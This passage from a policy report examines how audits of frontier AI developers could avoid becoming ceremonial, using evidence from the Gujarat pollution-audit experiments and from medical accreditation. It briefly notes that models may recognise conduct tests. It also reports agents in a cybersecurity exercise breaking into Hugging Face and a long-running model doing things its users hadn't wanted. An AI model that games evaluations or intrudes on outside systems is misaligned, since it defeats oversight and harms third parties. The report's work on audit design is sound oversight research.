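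The fifth premise holds in part. Outsiders can check what models can do, and transcripts give them a better record of conduct than most hospitals could provide. But nobody yet knows how to test conduct without the most capable models recognising the test, so money and better contracts will only partly fix this weakness.

### Whether losing approval would hurt

A frontier developer has no approval to lose that matters as much as LCME accreditation does to a medical school (Section 8), but governments and insurers could make approval valuable. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements into their purchasing rules and require frontier AI companies to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster would have good reason to read the audit before selling a policy. These requirements would give an auditor's verdict some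 of the force that licensing boards and Medicare give to an accreditor's. Licensing boards came to rely on the LCME without a federal order, so AI approval might also become important through many separate decisions.

The threat to shut down a developer may not be credible, which seriously weakens the comparison. A shutdown would hurt the schools, hospitals and firms that depend on the developer's products, and most of those customers would have done nothing wrong. A government might also hesitate to shut down one of a few domestic developers while foreign rivals kept working. By contrast, the ACGME could close a surgery residency in Los Angeles because most of American surgery carried on without it.

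Smaller sanctions are more believable. An approving body could suspend one model or activity and leave the rest of the company alone. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and continued to operate, so a developer can stop at least some activities without shutting down. A company might resist an order to suspend something more than a step it chose for itself, but it couldn't plausibly argue that compliance was impossible.

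Harsher penalties could also make companies less open. Much of what we know about the 2026 incidents comes from companies that went looking for them and published the results. If each incident put a company's approval at risk, a sensible executive might search fewer transcripts. Residents already underreport problems to the ACGME for the same reason. Penalizing late disclosure would discourage openness less than penalizing every disclosed incident.

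The sixth premise fails at present, but a legislature could largely fix that with one well-drafted law. Fixing the fifth will require research that may take years. If the law comes first, companies will stand to lose a great deal over tests of conduct that their models may recognise as tests. The companies that gain most might then be those whose models are best at recognising tests, whether or not anybody intended it.

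## Ways to make ceremonial compliance harder

Most remedies for ceremonial compliance replace evidence that a company writes for its auditor with evidence that is harder to stage. These remedies are easier to judge against a specific standard. Suppose an accreditor required AI developers to finish testing a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, before staff start using it. The standard would also require that a bad result be able to stop the release.

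### One standard at three levels

The accreditor could ask for a document, a process or a demonstrated result.

| Level | What would satisfy the standard | How a company could still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A policy that lists the tests, the results that would block a release, and the person who can block it | Nobody follows the policy, or it defines "use" so that a trial by 300 engineers doesn't count |
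| Process | For every model, a test report and a signed approval, both dated before staff got access | The testers had two days and barely tried to draw out the model's abilities, and the committee signs whatever it receives |
| Demonstrated result | System records show that no staff account reached the model before the tests ended, outsiders who repeat some tests get similar results, and a failing result keeps the model locked in a drill | The tests were sound but missed the danger |

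In the drill, an auditor enters a failing result for a dummy model into the company's release system without warning and checks whether staff can still open the model. This would help with the committee from Section 5 that has never changed a decision, because the auditor wouldn't have to wait for a real failure. But a drill can't show whether executives would override the block for a valuable launch, so the auditor should also ask for records of every past override.

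OpenAI has published material at the first two levels. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian law and the EU code. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, with alignment tests and close monitoring at that stage. These are sensible policies, but an outsider would need other evidence to know whether a review had ever held a model back.

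A case from July illustrates the last row of the table. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that while a few staff were using a model trained for very long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that the model's persistence had helped it disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture, but also gave it more chances to do things its users hadn't wanted. A developer could fully meet the worked standard and still have this problem, which is a means-ends gap.

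### The Gujarat experiment

All the remedies need auditors who report what they find. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how to get them. It tested changes to how auditors of factories in western India were chosen, paid and checked.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. On paper, the system had reasonable safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing a false report.

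Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably stopped taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

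- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

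Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules. The table gives the results for airborne particles from boiler chimneys.

| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old rules: just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| New rules: just below it | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old rules seem to have invented readings just low enough to pass without looking odd. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share to about 5%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

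In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more violations where the new rules applied. Better auditors therefore don't explain the change, and training or certifying auditors alone would not have addressed the problem.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a drop that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the drop was in water pollution. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

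Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where someone was likely to act on them. That is discouraging for AI audits, because a private reviewer's bad verdict on a developer has no automatic consequences (Section 8).

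The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. Two years may also be too short for plants, auditors and recheckers to learn to collude.

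Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat adopted it across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official can pick a friendly one. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* reports that the revised scheme also kept the fixed fee and the rechecks. It's harder to know whether the statewide version works as well, because it has no comparison group.

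### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor

AI developers choose their own outside reviewers, as Gujarat's factories used to. Brundage and colleagues note that philanthropy and payments from the developers together fund most of the organisations that do this work. A reviewer that refused developers' money would still depend on them for access to do its next review. So taking the choice of auditor away from the developer may matter even more than changing who pays.

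Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay for its audit. They do not yet recommend any of these because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

| Who pays | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | Their losses stop at the policy's limit, so they may neglect the largest disasters |
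| A pool run by a regulator | It is closest to the Gujarat design | A government that dislikes the findings could cut the money |
| Business customers | They want products that work | They have little reason to pay for checks on models the developer uses only internally |
| A levy on the industry | Every developer contributes | An industry body might prefer lenient auditors |

Paying auditors from a pool run by the regulator looks best for the standard used as an example here, because that standard protects the public more than it protects customers or insurers. A levy could fund the pool, and a fixed rule for assigning auditors would stop officials from choosing one to suit a particular company.

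Randomly assigning auditors will be harder than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Perhaps a handful of organisations could lead a full audit of a frontier developer, and each would need months to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, so assigning auditors every three years may be more practical than every year.

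Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% from each, above either threshold. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, which makes paying auditors from a pool more attractive.

### Checking the auditors

The Gujarat rechecks closed a gap between what auditors reported and what was there. AI auditors' reports could have a similar gap, but parts of their work would be easier to recheck. A saved copy of a model doesn't change from day to day as a factory's waste water does, so a second auditor can repeat a test on the same system a month later.

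Under the worked standard, a second team could rerun a random fifth of the dangerous-capability tests. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an audit at the second of their Assurance Levels would cost $1 million or more. At $1 million per audit, repeating one in five audits in full would raise the average cost by about $200,000. Rerunning only selected tests would cost less.

Rechecking works less well for judgements, because two teams might honestly disagree about whether a committee would dare to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues want to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" could have a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit.

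This oversight could become ceremonial too. Reading an auditor's files is much cheaper than repeating her tests, and an overseer short of money would be tempted to only read the files. Auditors would respond by producing better files. The overseer should therefore have to repeat a minimum share of the auditors' work each year and publish how often its results differed from theirs.

### Unannounced visits

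An unannounced visit can close a policy-practice gap, at least while the visitor is there. Deaths fell during surprise hospital inspections, but the drop disappeared once the inspectors left (Section 7). To check the worked standard, an auditor could arrive without warning, pick a model that staff were using that morning, and ask when its tests had finished. A company without proper records would have little time to make them up.

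More inspections don't help much if they go to the wrong places. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion experiment in Gujarat that doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants, with the regulator assigning the extra inspections at random. The plants became only slightly more compliant. An earlier version of the paper says these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected, and also more than twice as likely to be cited. The policy would therefore have looked successful if judged by the number of inspections and citations.

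The regulator did better when it chose which plants to inspect. It visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate from simulations that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

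AI auditors should therefore make most of their surprise visits to teams where other evidence looks worrying, such as a team that has just rushed out a model. They should still choose some visits at random, to test how well the targeting works (Section 3).

Unannounced visits would take little extra work where auditors already work on the company's premises, though they would interrupt engineers. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only in their highest Assurance Level, but auditors could start much sooner with surprise requests for records, which need no new technology. The visits become ceremonial once the company can predict them. If auditors always come in the week after a launch and ask for the same three files, the company will prepare those files in advance.

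### Staff surveys and interviews

Staff know whether people started using a model before its tests were finished, and they may know if the tests were too easy. Surveying staff can expose both problems.

The evidence from medicine is mostly about how to conduct surveys. Interns reported far more excessive hours to independent researchers, who never mentioned the ACGME's limits, than residents reported to the ACGME (Section 6). An outside body with no power to punish the company should therefore run the survey and ask about facts. "In the past six months, did you use a model whose safety tests were still running?" is a better question than "Does the company take safety seriously?"

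Anonymity is difficult in small teams, but there is an old statistical method for protecting people who answer awkward questions. Each employee privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what any single yes means, but the average is still informative. If a share *p* of staff used an untested model, the expected share of yes answers is

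0.5 + 0.5 × *p*.

If 60% of 400 employees answer yes, the estimate for *p* is 20%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 40 employees the margin would be about 30 points, so the method suits a whole company but is too imprecise for a single team.

A ten-minute survey of 3,000 people takes 500 hours of staff time, which is little for a company of that size. Interviews take longer but let the auditor follow up on odd answers. The auditor should pick interviewees from the staff directory, because the company could pick only contented employees. Brundage and colleagues would add protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for employees who reveal hidden computing power or theft.

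A survey becomes ceremonial when managers treat the score as a target. Before staff take it, managers might remind them how much the company has done for safety, or warn them that a bad result would delay the next launch. Auditors can reduce the incentive to do this if they use the answers to decide what to investigate and never impose a sanction based on the answers alone.

### Records that the work creates

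People write some records for an audit and leave others behind just by doing their jobs. In hospitals, parking-card times revealed more breaches of work-hour limits than residents had reported, as Buum and colleagues found. An AI company's systems can record when each staff account first reached a model and when each test finished. For the worked standard, these two times would settle most of the question:

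| Model (invented example) | Signed approval | Last test finished | First use by staff | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | 2 March | 5 March | Met |
| B | 10 June | 9 June | 1 June | Staff used it eight days too early |
| C | 4 September | 12 September | 15 September | The committee approved it before the tests were finished |

An auditor who checked only that every model had a test report and a signed approval would pass all three. The comparison closes a gap between policy and practice, but it can't show whether the tests were any good.

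Gujarat has also moved in this direction, with devices in factory chimneys that send live readings to the regulator. J-PAL reports that plants in Surat that joined a market for emission permits cut their pollution by 20% to 30% compared with plants that didn't. Both groups had the devices, so the difference doesn't show what the devices achieve on their own. It does suggest that continuous records make other policies possible, since a regulator couldn't run such a market on three visits a year.

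Developers probably keep many of the necessary logs already, for security and billing, so the main difficulties are storing them securely and protecting staff privacy. A company could make the logs less useful without falsifying anything. For example, if the auditor checks only one access system, engineers may reach early models through another, perhaps just because it is more convenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend random samples of logs and, for the highest levels of assurance, an independent account of how the company uses its computing power. If a company withholds records without good reason, they say the auditor should count this against it.

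### Reviews after releases and incidents

A review after an incident is the best chance to find a means-ends gap, because something has gone wrong even though the company may have followed its rules. After OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways the tests had missed, an auditor could have asked why the tests missed these failures and whether the new tests would catch a different one.

Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after major releases (Section 9), but they admit that nobody agrees yet on how large a change should trigger one. If the company decides, it can avoid a review by calling a new model an update or an incident an anomaly. For the worked standard, the trigger should be an event that a computer can record, such as the first time more than 20 employees get access to a new version.

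These reviews can be expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It assessed each piece of work before letting it resume, and the tighter security caused significant costs and delays. The delay probably gave staff a stronger reason to fix the problem than a report could have.

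After enough incidents, a company will have a template for incident reviews, and each review may end by recommending more staff training. The auditor can guard against this by returning six months later to see what changed.

### Publication of findings

Publication closes neither gap directly. It works, if at all, by giving customers, journalists and regulators a reason to press the company.

The Indian state of Maharashtra tests large polluting plants and publishes a rating of one to five stars for each. Pilot results reported by J-PAL suggest that a plant with a public rating is more likely to receive a legally actionable letter from the regulator. Perhaps officials find it harder to ignore a one-star plant when its rating is public. But a letter is only one step in a process, and knowing whether the plants became cleaner would be more useful.

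For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor has stated is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove. Using an arbitrator would be better than letting the company decide alone, as long as the arbitrator sees the full text.

A public summary can easily become ceremonial, because "we found no significant issues" could describe almost any audit. For the worked standard, the summary should give the number of models staff used that year, the number that finished their tests before staff used them, and the number of releases that the results delayed or stopped. A company could still make itself look careful by stopping a minor release it had never much wanted, so the auditor would also need to describe the most important case.

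### Secrecy, staffing, cost and rigid rules

Developers object that giving auditors more access creates more ways for secrets to leak. They have a point, since a stolen model could do far more harm than a late test report. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises and devices, with each seeing only part of the material. Companies already use similar arrangements when a possible buyer inspects their confidential files. Software can also let outsiders test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems that weren't in real use.

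The worked standard needs less secrecy than one might expect, because auditors can use a list of models and some dates to check whether staff used a model too early. But only a few vetted specialists should see the very sensitive material needed to judge the quality of a biological-weapons test.

The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time people working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They suggest training academics, and letting people who recently left a developer do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor. Both would help, but neither would produce experienced lead auditors within a year. If the law requires more audits than the available auditors can do properly, they will cut corners, and the audits will be ceremonial from the start.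 It would be wiser to begin with checks that need few experts, such as comparing dates in logs.

Companies will also complain about the burden. The fees are small for them, but delay and engineers' time cost much more. Medical accreditors added requirements for years before the ACGME began to cut them. An AI accreditor could avoid some of that buildup by dropping a required document whenever it adds a check on results. For example, if access logs show that staff waited for the tests, the company doesn't need to submit a ten-page description of how it makes them wait.

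The last objection is that rules keep poor practices in place. Early AI regulations often identified the most capable models by the computing power used in their initial training. Developers now rely more on later training and on computing power at the time of use, so that measure has become less informative. The worked standard could also become outdated. OpenAI learned about some failures only by letting a few people use the model, so if a rule forbade all use until every test was finished, some problems might not be found until many more people had access.

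Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals fixed and letting the practices change. Here the goal would be that no model is widely used inside the company until someone with the power to stop it has seen good evidence about its dangers. A developer could then propose a trial with 20 closely monitored staff, and the auditor would decide whether that met the goal. Each detailed rule could also expire after a year unless the accreditor renewed it.

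If auditors can approve exceptions, a company can look for an auditor who will accept a weak substitute for a requirement. That risk is much smaller if the company can't choose its auditor, so an accreditor should decide how to assign auditors before it lets them approve exceptions.
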